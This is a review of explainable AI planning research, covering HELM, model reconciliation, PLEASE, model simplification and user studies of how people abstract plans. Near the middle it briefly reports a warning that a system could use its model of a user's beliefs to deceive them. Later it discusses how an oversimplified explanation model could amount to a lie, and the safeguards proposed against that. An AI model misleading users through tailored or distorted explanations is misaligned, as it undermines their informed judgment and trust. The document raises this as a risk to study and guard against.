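The greedy explanations were only 1% to 7% longer and took 40% to 76% less time. But with a single foil, the greedy method was slower in three of the five domains because it first computes which foils each fluent refutes. The 2018 preprint and the 2021 article report the same run times, but the preprint describes the version with uncertain effects and the article describes simple deletion, so it is unclear which version was timed.

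In the rover domain, answering a single foil took fewer than four changes on average, out of 169. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, it took 51. The Sokoban explanation still concerned only one kind of fact, but that kind probably applies to many squares of the board. A person would need a general rule or a picture instead of 51 separate changes, and the designer using HELM has to produce it.

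### Less detail and mental effort

Sreedharan and colleagues tested whether people find simpler models easier to use by asking 28 students at Arizona State University to play a version of Sokoban. The player had to turn on a switch before pushing a box to its target. The students knew which actions they could take, but not what the actions did or required. Whenever they tried something impossible, they saw an explanation. Half saw the complete state, all the preconditions and the full model of the game. The other half saw the same information reduced to one unmet precondition, chosen at random. If students in this second group failed again, the next explanation added another fluent.

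| Average result | Full detail | Less detail |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 201 s | 164 s |
| Total workload | 10.1 | 8.4 |
| Mental demand | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Frustration | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Performance | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The workload scores come from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire where higher numbers mean more strain. The last three rows are parts of the total, weighted by how much each mattered to the participant. Mental demand accounts for most of the difference between the groups. The performance score rises when people feel less successful, and it was higher with less detail. The article calls the difference in mental demand significant but reports no statistical test or measure of spread. With 14 people per group, a few slow players could have shifted the averages considerably.

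The study supports the general idea that a person with a specific problem is better off with less information. It is weaker evidence for HELM itself, because the explanations did not come from HELM's search for a minimal explanation. The students were also solving a puzzle themselves, whereas HELM's users want to understand another agent's plan. The study did not test whether the group given less detail had learned enough of the rules to handle a different puzzle.

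### When no plan would work

Sometimes the user wants to know why there is no plan. For example, a customer orders one taxi for herself and three friends, but the booking system will offer only two taxis. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) uses the lattice to explain such refusals in three steps.

1. Find the simplest model in which the task is still impossible. Because of the one-sided guarantee, it must be impossible in the full model too.
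2. Move up to a slightly simpler model in which the task is possible, and find its landmarks.
3. Test the landmarks in order in the model from step 1, and report the first one that the agent cannot reach.

The landmarks have to come from a simpler model because an impossible task has no plans to extract them from. Any real plan would still have to reach them, since it would also work in the simpler model. In the taxi example, one landmark is having three passengers on board. A new city rule allows only two, so the system can give that limit as the reason the task is impossible.

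This version also accepts a rough outline from the user, such as "get the sample without going to the lander". The program adds the outline to the task as a constraint and explains why no plan satisfies it. HELM needs a foil to list every action in order, which few people would bother to do. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) also turns the user's question into a constraint on the planning problem, but does not try to correct the user's model. Both approaches need a way to translate an everyday question into a formal constraint.

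In tests on five domains, the explanations were almost equally short whether or not the program knew the user's model. In two domains, the program was faster without knowing it, because it did more of its work in simpler models. The rover problems still took about six minutes each.

In two surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, people chose which explanation they preferred for why a delivery could not follow a suggested route. In the first, 37 of 39 people chose an explanation that named the unreachable landmark over a list of three failed plans. In the second, 60 people chose among three options, two that included the landmark and one that gave only a single failed plan. About 75% chose an option with the landmark. Random choice would have given 67%, so this is weak evidence that landmarks help. Neither survey tested whether people understood the explanation they preferred.

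### Users who are mistaken

HELM's main assumption is that users lack some knowledge but have no false beliefs. People often do have false beliefs, and *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) treats disagreements between a user and a robot about the state of the world as a reason to model what the user believes. In the rover example, the engineer may know that solar charging requires active panels but wrongly believe that they are on. HELM would incorrectly infer from the engineer's question that the solar fluent is missing from their model, but its answer would still work because it includes the fact that the panels are off.

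Sreedharan and colleagues extend this reasoning to false beliefs in general. If the user could be wrong about any fluent, HELM starts from a model with no fluents and finds a set that makes the foil fail. It then explains the starting value of each fluent in the set and every action that requires or changes it. Once the user accepts this explanation, their other false beliefs cannot make the foil work, because the explained fluents are enough to make it fail. The proof assumes that the user's model contains no fluents that the planner's lacks. For example, it does not cover an operator who imagines that the rover carries a spare battery if the planner's model has no fluent for one.

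Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that this protection can make the explanations much larger, since they may repeat a lot that the user already knows. They did not test this case separately. Refuting the foil may also leave the user confused about the agent's own plan. For example, an operator who wrongly thinks that rubble blocks the way to the lander can accept that driving straight to the site would fail but still not see how the rover's route could work.

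Model reconciliation deals with false beliefs directly. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) start with the planner's model and an estimate of the user's. They look for the fewest changes to the user's model that would make the agent's plan optimal in it. A change can add something the user does not know or remove something false.

One example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Its "tuck" action does both. To deliver a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks, moves and puts it down. A user who does not know these rules thinks tucking is a wasted step. Adding just the rule that moving requires a tucked arm to the user's model corrects this, because the robot's plan is then the shortest one that works in that model.

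However, this explanation can stop working when the user learns more. If the user later finds out that moving also requires a lowered torso, but still does not know that tucking lowers it, the robot's plan will look impossible. Chakraborti and colleagues also define a longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever else the user learns. HELM avoids the problem by explaining all the uses of a fluent together, which is one reason its explanations can be larger.

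Model reconciliation also requires more than HELM does. The designer needs an explicit model of the user's beliefs, and the user must be as good at planning as the program. The explanation must show that the agent's plan is better than every alternative, including those the user never thought of. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans, and points out that optimal planning is undecidable for hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with discrete steps. Several explanations may also be equally short, but *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users do not value them equally, so the number of changes is an incomplete measure of quality.

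HELM and model reconciliation both assume the planner's model is correct. But if the operator has just seen a photograph of the rover with its solar panels working, the planner's model needs correcting. Belle (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, gives a formal account in which the user can correct the agent's model or suggest actions for its plan. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, warn that a system could use its model of a user's beliefs to deceive them as well as to choose a helpful explanation.

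### Starting from the words a user knows

It may be easier to find out which words a user knows than what they believe. *PLEASE* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2023) therefore requires only a list of task-related terms the user knows. A model of the user's beliefs is optional and may be incomplete or wrong. PLEASE removes unfamiliar terms from an explanation, whereas HELM adds missing fluents to the user's model.

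It does this through an operation called forgetting, which combines the statements that contain a term so that the term drops out. Applied to the rover, their worked example starts with four statements:

- The rover is at the rock.
- The rover has been to the lander.
- If the rover has been to the lander, its battery is above 75%.
- If the rover is at the rock and its battery is above 75%, it can take a sample.

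To forget the battery, the program merges the last two statements into one: "If the rover is at the rock and has been to the lander, it can take a sample." The explanation now has three statements and uses only terms the user knows. Forgetting preserves every conclusion that does not mention the forgotten term, so the user can still work out that the rover can take a sample.

The user can no longer see why the lander matters. In the rover model by Sreedharan and colleagues, taking a sample drains the battery to 75% or below, so the rover has to recharge before it can take another. A user who knows about the battery could predict the second trip to the lander, but one who has read only the shorter version might expect the rover to take two samples in a row.

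PLEASE first uses an existing model reconciliation program to find a full explanation, then tries forgetting different sets of unfamiliar terms until the explanation fits a maximum length set by the user. Vasileiou and Yeoh do not remove every unfamiliar term, because that could reduce the explanation to "the rover can take a sample because it can take a sample", so the final version may still contain words the user does not know. On 12 planning problems with the default settings, the method took between 0.1 seconds and about three minutes, most of it spent finding the full explanation.

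Vasileiou and Yeoh tested the idea on 120 people recruited online. The participants supervised an imaginary robot that moved across a grid and sent data, and they received an explanation of why it had sent the data. The researchers had replaced some of the terms with random Greek letters and told each participant what one, two or three of the letters meant. Half received an explanation that used only terms they knew, and the rest received the standard version. The table shows average ratings out of 5.

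| Letters explained | Helped me understand: personalised | Standard | Confident that I understand: personalised | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.90 | 2.65 | 4.15 | 2.30 |
| Two | 4.45 | 2.60 | 4.30 | 2.65 |
| Three | 3.60 | 2.70 | 3.45 | 2.75 |

The personalised version scored significantly higher on all seven survey questions when one or two letters were explained. With three letters explained, it scored significantly higher on only three questions, and the difference in confidence was not significant.

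The comparison favoured the personalised explanations because the standard version contained symbols that meant nothing to the participants. Real users can often guess at an unfamiliar term such as "battery threshold" or ask about it. The survey also measured only how people felt about the explanations. Asking participants to predict when the robot would next send data would have shown whether the shorter explanation left out something they needed.

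## Finding the simplest model that still answers the question

HELM and PLEASE adapt an explanation to the facts or words a user knows. Neither helps someone who knows all the facts but can't work out what follows from them, like a chess player who knows the rules but misses a checkmate five moves ahead. Baier, Keane and colleagues note in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that making each choice in a sequence requires considering all the future states it could lead to, and that even a simple kind of plan may have hundreds or thousands of steps.

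Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025), in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, define the inferential gap as the difference between what a planner and a user can work out from the same model. They address it by building a new, smaller model for each question, with only enough detail to answer it. Their framework assumes that the user has no model of the task, whereas HELM starts from what the user might already believe.

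### Why the robot cannot bake a cake

Someone asks a household robot to bake a cake, and the robot replies that it can't. Its planner has considered every arm movement and every chance of a slip without finding a plan that works. Showing the user this search would not help. The task would be impossible even if the robot never slipped and could reach everything, because it has no whisk to make the batter. The robot can therefore show the user a small model in which mixing requires a whisk, along with an imagined attempt that fails at the mixing step.

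The user's question is implicitly contrastive, because the user expected some policy to work and wants to know why the planner found no solution. The foil is therefore every policy the robot could follow, so showing that one policy fails would not be enough.

The planner answers by establishing a criterion, which is a limit that no policy can beat. For the cake, the criterion is that no policy has any chance of reaching the goal. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that every contrastive question an optimal planner can answer comes down to one of three criteria:

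- No policy can reach the goal.
- No policy reaches the goal with a probability above X.
- No policy costs less than X.

For example, if a user asks why a trip takes more than an hour, the cost is time and X is 60 minutes. If the user suggests an alternative policy, X comes from the cost or success rate of the agent's own policy.

The framework also needs a measure of human effort, Comp_H(M, κ), which is the time a person would take to check criterion κ in model M, or infinity if they never could. Nobody knows this function, so the program uses a stand-in, such as the time a planner takes or the length of the model's description.

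A transformation turns one model into another. It is simplifying if it reduces the effort, and sound if any criterion that holds in the new model also holds in the original. This is the same one-sided guarantee that HELM relies on, extended to tasks with chance and costs. The program looks for the sequence of sound transformations T that will

minimise Comp_H(T(M), κ), subject to κ holding in T(M).

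Even then, the user may not see why the criterion holds, so the explanation includes extra information, called a witness, to demonstrate it. A witness can be a proof, an example of what would happen, or a changed version of the task in which the criterion fails. Short proofs usually leave out steps. For example, a list of action values shows that one action is better than another but not where the values come from.

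The robot's imagined attempt shows one failure, but it does not prove that every attempt would fail, so the user also needs the small model to see that there is no other way to make batter. People seem to like having both. In the second of the 2019 surveys by Sreedharan and colleagues, 44% of people chose the unreachable landmark together with a failed plan, more than chose either one alone.

### Four ways to shrink a model

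The simplest transformation drops fluents, as in HELM, then merges any outcomes that have become identical. It adds their probabilities and keeps the lowest cost. For example, mixing might produce plain batter half the time, batter with bubbles a quarter of the time and no batter otherwise. Without the fluent for bubbles, mixing produces batter three quarters of the time. Dropping fluents can make the goal look easier or less costly to reach, but never harder, so it is sound for any set of fluents as long as no action has a negative cost.

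Determinization removes randomness by replacing each action with several, one for each possible outcome, and letting the planner choose between them. For example, mixing becomes two actions, one that always gives plain batter and one that always gives batter with bubbles. If the robot cannot bake a cake even when it can choose every outcome, the real task is impossible. Likewise, if the fastest plan with chosen outcomes takes over an hour, the real average must too. Determinization is always sound, but it makes every chance of success either 0 or 1, so the program has to keep the randomness if the user asks why the robot succeeds only 75% of the time.

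The program can also split off a subproblem by replacing the goal with a landmark, a fact that every successful run must make true. For the cake, the new goal is to have batter. Reaching a landmark is at least as likely as reaching the final goal and takes no more effort, so if the robot can't make batter, it can't bake a cake. If the robot could thaw a frozen cake instead, batter would no longer be a landmark and this would not follow. The replacement is useless if the obstacle comes after the landmark. A robot with a whisk but no oven can make batter, so an explanation of why it can't bake a cake has to include the baking.

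*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) uses unreachable waypoints, which resemble landmarks, to explain failures in tasks that combine discrete steps with continuous change.

Local approximation keeps only the part of the model that matters in the present situation. The robot's model may include actions for using an industrial mixer, but these are irrelevant in a house. To find irrelevant actions, the program starts with the facts that are true now and repeatedly adds every fact that some action could make true, until there are none left to add. It assumes that each action has its best outcome and that facts, once true, stay true. It then removes every action and fact it has not reached.

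Removing actions can make a task look harder than it is. If a designer left out a hand mixer that the robot could fetch from a cupboard, the robot would wrongly appear unable to make batter in the smaller model. Local approximation is therefore sound only if the smaller model includes the starting state and everything the robot could encounter under both the lowest-cost policy and the policy most likely to succeed.

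This condition keeps the answer correct but can remove facts that a useful explanation needs. The robot has no whisk and no way to get one, so the program never reaches "has a whisk" or the action of mixing by hand, and would remove both along with the industrial mixer. The remaining model would be very simple and would correctly show no way to make batter, but the user would not learn about the whisk. In their user study, Sreedharan and colleagues instead worked backwards from the goal and removed actions that could not contribute to it. For the cake, that would keep the whisk but also the industrial mixer, which could make batter in a factory. Logically, "the robot has no whisk" and "the robot is not in a cake factory" are equally good reasons for the failure, but a person would mention the whisk because it is much easier to fix.

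### Searching in stages

Trying every combination of transformations would require the program to solve a planning problem for each one, and 30 transformations have over a billion combinations. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore also offer a staged version, which they call stratified search.

1. Start with a model that contains only the fluents in the goal.
2. Add other fluents, trying small sets first, until the criterion holds.
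3. Among the models with the fewest fluents, choose the one with the lowest estimated effort.
4. Remove the randomness, and keep this change if the criterion still holds.
5. Replace the goal with a landmark, on the same condition.
6. Apply local approximation, on the same condition.

In a model where the only fluent is "has a cake", baking requires nothing, so the robot succeeds. Adding "has batter" doesn't change this, because mixing still requires nothing. Adding "has a whisk" rules out mixing by hand, but the robot can still use the industrial mixer until the program also adds "in a cake factory". With these four fluents, the task is impossible.

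The program drops fluents (true-or-false facts) first because dropping each one halves the number of possible states. The order in which it drops them makes no difference. It applies local approximation last because fewer actions are relevant to a nearer goal.

The staged search can miss the model that is easiest for a person to understand, because it never considers one with an extra fluent, even if that fluent would make the explanation much clearer. Krarup, Coles and colleagues, in *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, object that Sreedharan and colleagues use abstraction "essentially for efficiency" and do not consider which abstractions are useful to people. This fairly describes the search order, which depends on the number of states rather than on what people find easy.

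### Do smaller models help people?

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the four transformations on 180 people recruited through the research-participant website Prolific. Each person read a dialogue in which a traveller asks why a trip from home to a flight cannot take only an hour. The full model had 11 actions, four of them with random results. The simplest version had six fluents and no randomness, ended at the airport terminal instead of on the plane, and left out actions that could not help the traveller get there.

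Six groups of 30 people took part. One group saw the simplest version, four saw versions with one transformation missing, and one saw the full model. Every explanation included a sample trip as a witness. Participants then had to choose from five possible ways for the traveller to speed up the trip, two of which were correct. They had 15 minutes, and the two people in each group who got all the right answers fastest received a bonus.

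The table excludes people who ran out of time or failed a question checking whether they had read the instructions. An answer counts as correct if it included at least one of the two correct options, and the times cover only people who answered correctly.

| Version | Characters of text | Correct | Satisfied | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four transformations | 1,493 | 22 of 27 (81%) | 85% | 238 s |
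| Randomness left in | 1,805 | 23 of 27 (85%) | 81% | 281 s |
| No local approximation | 2,274 | 24 of 27 (89%) | 81% | 370 s |
| No subproblem | 2,429 | 17 of 24 (71%) | 67% | 249 s |
| No fluents dropped | 3,211 | 20 of 24 (83%) | 67% | 300 s |
| Full model | 4,596 | 18 of 21 (86%) | 90% | 394 s |

People who saw the simplest version were 156 seconds faster on average than those who saw the full model (p = 0.0004). They were also significantly faster than the groups without local approximation (p = 0.002) and without dropped fluents (p = 0.03), although the last result would not be significant after a standard correction for five comparisons. Removing the randomness and splitting off a subproblem had no significant effect on time.

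Much of the time saved may be reading time. The full model's explanation was about 3,100 characters longer, or roughly 500 words, which takes an average reader about two minutes. But length does not explain all of the difference, because the version without local approximation was about 900 characters shorter than the one with all the fluents, yet people took 70 seconds longer to answer. Irrelevant actions seem to slow readers down more than their length would suggest.

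The study does not show that simplification improves understanding. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a "pretty drastic reduction" in correct answers, from 22 people with the simplest version to 18 with the full model. However, they had excluded nine of the 30 people given the full model and only three of the 30 given the simplest version. Among those who remained, the share of correct answers was slightly higher with the full model. The exclusions could hide a real disadvantage of the full model if its longer text made more people run out of time. But even with everyone counted, 73% answered correctly with the simplest version and 60% with the full model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

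The group that had to follow the trip all the way to the plane had the lowest share of correct answers. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that reasoning over a longer sequence leads people to wrong conclusions. This is plausible, but a gap of 10 percentage points between groups of 27 and 24 is weak evidence for it.

The people who saw the full model were the most satisfied, even though they took the longest. Sreedharan and colleagues suspect that the amount of detail impressed them. A company that chose explanations by customer ratings might therefore choose the kind that takes people the longest.

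### Do smaller models help a solver?

The researchers also tested the staged search on 63 planning problems in seven domains. They measured how large each model was and how quickly a standard planning program could solve it. The table gives the averages for each domain.

| Domain | Criterion | Model size | Solving time | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | cost | 67 → 25 | 1.6 → 1.2 s | 97 s |
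| Elevators | cost | 75 → 8 | 58 → 1.1 s | 10 s |
| Zenotravel | cost | 81 → 26 | 534 → 1.3 s | 11,357 s |
| Bottleneck | impossible goal | 145 → 116 | 60 → 1.6 s | 56 s |
| Blocksworld with a time limit | probability | 115 → 63 | 1.0 → 0.9 s | 6,477 s |
| Drive | probability | 422 → 51 | 0.06 → 0.13 s | 1.3 s |
| Exploding Blocksworld | probability | 77 → 19 | 54 → 0.2 s | 12 s |

The Elevators models shrank by 90%, but the Bottleneck models shrank by only 20% and are probably still too large for a person to follow. The search took over three hours per problem in Zenotravel, far too long for a conversation.

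The stand-ins for human effort can also give conflicting results. In Drive, the simplified model was 88% smaller than the original but took twice as long to solve. In Bottleneck, solving the simplified model was 37 times faster, although its description was hardly any shorter. Solving time is therefore a doubtful guide to how quickly a person would understand either model.

### Using the small model for another question

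The framework requires the small model to be accurate only about the user's question. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) provides a way to judge this idea by comparing AI explanations with deliberate distortions in science. On one influential view, a distortion is acceptable if it changes only details that make no difference to the result. For example, the ideal gas law assumes that gas particles do not interact, which hardly matters at low pressure and high temperature.

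A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution failed this test. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. As a result, the model attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption.

The robot's small model passes the test for the original question, because slips and arm movements make no difference when there is no whisk. But if the user buys a whisk, the details that the program removed start to matter. Nothing in the small model would then prevent the robot from baking a cake, although in reality its arm might not reach the oven.

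The travel task shows how large such errors can be. Without randomness, the fastest way to the terminal is to walk to the station (15 minutes), catch the express train (25), ride it downtown (50) and take a shuttle (15). This takes 105 minutes, which is enough to explain why the trip takes more than an hour. But in the full model, the traveller has only a 50% chance of catching the express, and each 50-minute ride has only a 50% chance of reaching the downtown station. Only one traveller in four would reach the terminal in 105 minutes. Another one in four would catch no train and have no way to continue, and the rest would take longer. Those who catch a train take 235 minutes on average to reach the terminal. Anyone who used the 105-minute figure to decide when to leave home would probably miss their flight.

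A sound model can also be so absurd that few people would accept it as an explanation. The program cannot drop the fluent for the traveller's cash voucher, which pays for either a taxi or the shuttle but not both, because the taxi and shuttle together would then appear to take 30 minutes. But it could drop every fluent except those for the voucher, the downtown station and the terminal. The traveller could then ride the express without catching it first and reach the terminal in 65 minutes, and the criterion would still hold.

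Sreedharan and colleagues recognise that a very simple model could amount to a lie, so they include two safeguards. First, every transformation must be sound for all criteria, not just the current one. If a user applies the small model to another question and concludes that something is impossible or must cost at least a certain amount, that conclusion also holds in the full model. Second, the system must tell the user that the model is simplified and, where possible, how it differs from the original.

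Sreedharan and colleagues argue that soundness for all criteria prevents unwarranted trust, because the small model never discourages a user from asking about something the robot can do. However, these models make goals look easier to reach than they are, so they can create too much trust. For example, a user who believes that the robot needs only a whisk has no reason to ask another question.

The user study did not test for this problem. Participants had to say what would make the trip faster, and soundness does not guarantee such conclusions, because a change that helps in the small model may not help in the full one. No group saw the same explanation without a label, so the study also cannot show whether labels help.

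Research on simpler AI systems suggests a general label may not be enough. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people four types of explanation for medical predictions. Depending on the type, 50% to 85% of people correctly judged a statement that the explanation covered, but at most 39% recognised when an explanation lacked the information needed to judge a statement. The two types people understood best were also among the most misleading, and people who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who noticed its limits.

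In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit decision. Participants often invented an answer when an explanation did not contain one, and giving them more explanations did not reliably correct the mistake. The researchers then built a chatbot that points out what the current explanation cannot support, says why, and provides another explanation that answers the question. In a study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

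These studies concerned single predictions rather than plans, but the same remedy would suit the robot. It could add that the missing whisk alone rules out a cake, but that getting one might not make the cake possible. It could then run its planner on the full model with a whisk added, and tell the user whether anything else prevents the cake before they buy one.

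## How people themselves leave out detail

HELM and similar methods use logic and search time to choose which details to remove. Their designers assume that people follow a plan more easily with less detail, and perhaps that people would leave out similar things themselves. To test this, some researchers have asked people to explain plans in their own words, and others have recorded what people notice while they plan.

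### Removing detail until two plans cost the same

Suppose a planner sends truck 1 with a parcel, and the user asks why it did not send truck 2. In *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024) answer such questions by adding the user's choice to the problem as a rule and finding the best plan that obeys it. If that plan is slower, their program removes details from both versions of the problem until the best plan for each takes the same time. The removed details are a cause of the difference in time.

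As in HELM, removing a detail never raises the cost of the best plan. Krarup and colleagues can remove a whole fluent, a single precondition, an action's duration or a scheduled event, such as meat spoiling after 22 minutes.

In an invented version of the truck example, loading takes 6 minutes. Truck 1 then drives over a bridge and arrives after 30 minutes in total. Truck 2 is too heavy for the bridge, so it takes a detour and arrives after 50 minutes. If the program lifts the weight limit, both trucks take 30 minutes, so the limit explains the difference.

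Other removals can also close the gap. To compare them, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, define two measures. Convergence is the share of the gap that disappears, and perturbation is how far the cost of the original plan changes:

convergence = 1 − |M(π_α) − M(π′_α)| / |M(π) − M(π′)|

perturbation = |M(π) − M(π_α)| / M(π)

Here M is the cost of a plan, π is the best original plan, π′ is the best plan under the user's rule, and α marks the same plans after the removal.

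| Detail removed | Original plan (truck 1) | User's choice (truck 2) | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 min | 50 min | – | – |
| Weight limit on the bridge | 30 min | 30 min | 1 | 0 |
| All driving times | 6 min | 6 min | 1 | 0.8 |
| Roadworks on the detour | 30 min | 40 min | 0.5 | 0 |
| Loading time | 24 min | 44 min | 0 | 0.2 |

Removing all driving times closes the gap only by removing most of the task. Any two trucks would be equally fast if driving took no time. Krarup and colleagues therefore prefer a convergence of 1 with a perturbation of 0, which only the weight limit achieves here. If no plan satisfies the user's rule, they give the missing plan a very high cost so that the formulas still work.

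Both measures are based only on plan cost, so an explanation can score well and still confuse a reader. In one of the 2024 tests, a refrigerated truck could deliver meat and cereals in 25 minutes. An ordinary truck needed 35, because the meat would have spoiled on the shorter route. The program tried 585 combinations of removals, and 489 of them brought the two plans to within two minutes of each other. Eight tied for best. One removed the time limit on the meat, which is an obvious and sensible explanation. Another removed the requirement that food be inside a truck, so the refrigerated truck could keep the meat fresh at the depot while the ordinary truck delivered it.

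### Asking people why a plan is worse

Krarup and colleagues recruited 20 participants aged 18 to 57 through Prolific to find out which explanations people would choose. Each participant worked through four tasks: delivering food by truck, photographing planets and stars with a satellite, building two houses, and collecting rock and soil data with a rover. For each one, they saw a description, a picture and the best plan. Twice per task, the researchers then imposed a constraint, such as using a different truck, and asked why the result was worse. In five of the eight cases the new plan took longer, and in the other three no plan worked.

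The participants wrote 160 explanations, each 7 to 88 words long. Two coders listed the features of the task that each explanation gave as reasons. For example, one person wrote that the train was faster than the cart but that the train and its rails took time to build. This counted as two abstractions, one for each building time. The explanations contained 265 abstractions, 53 of them distinct. The researchers removed each feature separately from a formal version of the task and calculated its convergence and perturbation.

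The coders also classified each explanation as causal if it gave a reason for the difference or descriptive if it only described the difference ("more steps are involved"). They agreed on 89% of the classifications. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when coders always agree, was 0.63.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Explanations correspond to abstractions | 151 of 160 explanations (94%) |
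| The abstractions close the whole gap | 159 of 265 abstractions (60%) |
| Those that close it do not perturb the original plan | 127 of 159 abstractions (80%) |
| Each explanation uses a single abstraction | 71 of 151 explanations (47%) |
| The content comes from the task, the question, the plans or reasoning about them | 88% of the text |
| Explanations are causal | 123 of 160 explanations (77%) |

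The results for abstraction, closing the gap, leaving the plan unperturbed and causal explanation were significantly above 50%. The result for single abstractions was not, and the researchers did not test the result about sources.

The 94% is weak evidence that people think by abstraction, because the coders counted almost any feature a person gave as a reason. It is hard to explain why a plan takes longer without mentioning a duration or a requirement. Someone imagining the task without a detail might write, "If the bridge had no weight limit, either truck would do." But the researchers traced only 0.4% of the text to the simplified versions of the tasks. They attributed another 29% to contrastive reasoning, which covers both comparisons between the two plans and imagined alternatives, so it may include some cases where people imagined the task without a detail. The result does show that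 people explain a plan by picking out a few of its features.

People sometimes pick the wrong features. Removing 48 of the 265 features (18%) did not reduce the gap, and 27 of those came from one question about the satellite, in which participants had to explain why a plan with two cameras took longer than a plan with one. Many blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate the extra camera, but the satellite could do that during other actions. A program that copied people's explanations too closely would repeat this mistake.

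In another case, the measure may be at fault. When asked why the food delivery became impossible with a large, unrefrigerated truck, people most often said that the truck was too heavy for the bridge. Lifting the weight limit does make the delivery possible, which answers the question. But the truck would then have to drive for 35 minutes, compared with 25 in the original plan, so the researchers classified the weight limit as only a partial explanation. The 60% for closing the whole gap therefore understates how often people gave a good answer.

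More than half of the explanations with an abstraction used at least two, and one used five. Krarup and colleagues nevertheless recommend minimal explanations. In a companion paper about faster search, they describe the study as showing that people tend to use fewer abstractions, and their program skips any combination that contains a smaller working one. A logical argument for minimal explanations is that removing more details can only change the original plan further, but the study does not show that people prefer them.

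The significance tests also treat all the answers as independent, although each person gave eight. The comparison with 50% is arbitrary too. A better baseline would be the share of each task's removable features that close the gap.

Four of the five researchers had developed the 2024 method, and they coded the answers largely in terms of details that method can remove. Agreement between the coders shows that two people can apply this scheme consistently, but researchers with another theory might have sorted the same answers into different categories, such as obstacles and delays. Krarup and colleagues call the study exploratory and leave confirmation to later work. The study is most useful as a catalogue of the reasons people gave for these four tasks. The catalogue seems fairly complete because new kinds of explanation had stopped appearing by the end.

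### What people notice in a maze

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) tested whether people already leave out detail while planning, before they explain the plan. Participants moved a dot through mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had fixed walls in the centre and several obstacles that changed from maze to maze, and participants could see the whole maze before they moved.

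Ho and colleagues call a simplified version of the task a construal. In the mazes, a construal is the set of obstacles that a person takes into account. Its value is

value of representation = U(π_c) − |c|,

where c is the set of obstacles, |c| is their number, and U(π_c) is the result of making a plan with only those obstacles in mind and then following it in the real maze. Each step costs 1, so the model treats remembering one obstacle as equal in cost to one extra step.

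Suppose obstacle A blocks the direct route, B blocks the obvious way around A, and C sits in a far corner. The best route takes 14 steps. If we ignore a small discount in the model, someone who considers A and B scores −14 − 2 = −16. Considering all three gives −17, because C adds mental effort without improving the route. Someone who considers only A plans a route straight into B and gets stuck, which is far worse. The model therefore predicts that people will tend to notice A and B but not C. It gives each obstacle a probability of being noticed, since people do not always choose the best construal.

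Ho and colleagues analysed data from 825 people in several experiments. Some participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Others saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to remember which was correct. In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until the participant moved the mouse over them, so the researchers could see what people looked at while planning. Some mazes included obstacles far from the best route that still affected which route was best. The table shows how much of the variation between obstacles the model explained.

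| Measure | First set of mazes | Mazes with distant but relevant obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 53% | 74% |
| Awareness, when obstacles disappeared after the first step | 44% | – |
| Correct recall | – | 87% |
| Confidence in recall | – | 81% |
| Whether people uncovered the obstacle | 42% | 61% |
| How long they looked at it | 30% | 48% |

This is good evidence that people plan with only part of what they see. To rule out simpler explanations, the researchers showed the same patterns to people who had no route to plan, and had others follow a trail of "breadcrumbs" through the mazes. Even after they accounted for the results from these two groups, the model improved predictions of what the planners remembered.

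The percentages are for averages across participants, though, and the model would predict any one person less well. The researchers also adjusted the model's settings separately for each measure. A table in Ho and colleagues' 2021 preprint shows that in the first two experiments, an obstacle's distance from the route contributed more to predicting awareness than the model did.

### Noticing what gets in the way

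Ho and colleagues' model describes which obstacles are worth noticing but not how a person finds them. Calculating its predictions requires planning a route for every possible set of obstacles. Seven obstacles give 128 sets, so this takes much more computation than planning once with all seven. Ho and colleagues state that they do not mean this calculation as a description of human thought.

In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose a process that needs less computation. At first, the planner has only the start, the goal and the central walls in mind. It imagines following a route and checks each step against the picture. If it finds an obstacle in the way, it adds that obstacle and plans again. It may also forget obstacles it has not needed for a while.

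When Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze data, their model was much better than the earlier one at predicting which hidden obstacles people uncovered, with correlations of 0.88 against 0.65 in one experiment and 0.95 against 0.74 in another. The two models predicted recall almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93.

Chen and colleagues compared the models by asking people to predict where a ball would land after falling through a set of obstacles. Some obstacles deflected the ball without changing which section of the floor it reached. The earlier model predicts that people will ignore these obstacles because they don't affect the answer, but people remembered them well. In scenes designed to distinguish the models, the new model's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with people's memory, against −0.65 for the earlier model. In other scenes, the correlations were 0.87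 and 0.82 respectively.

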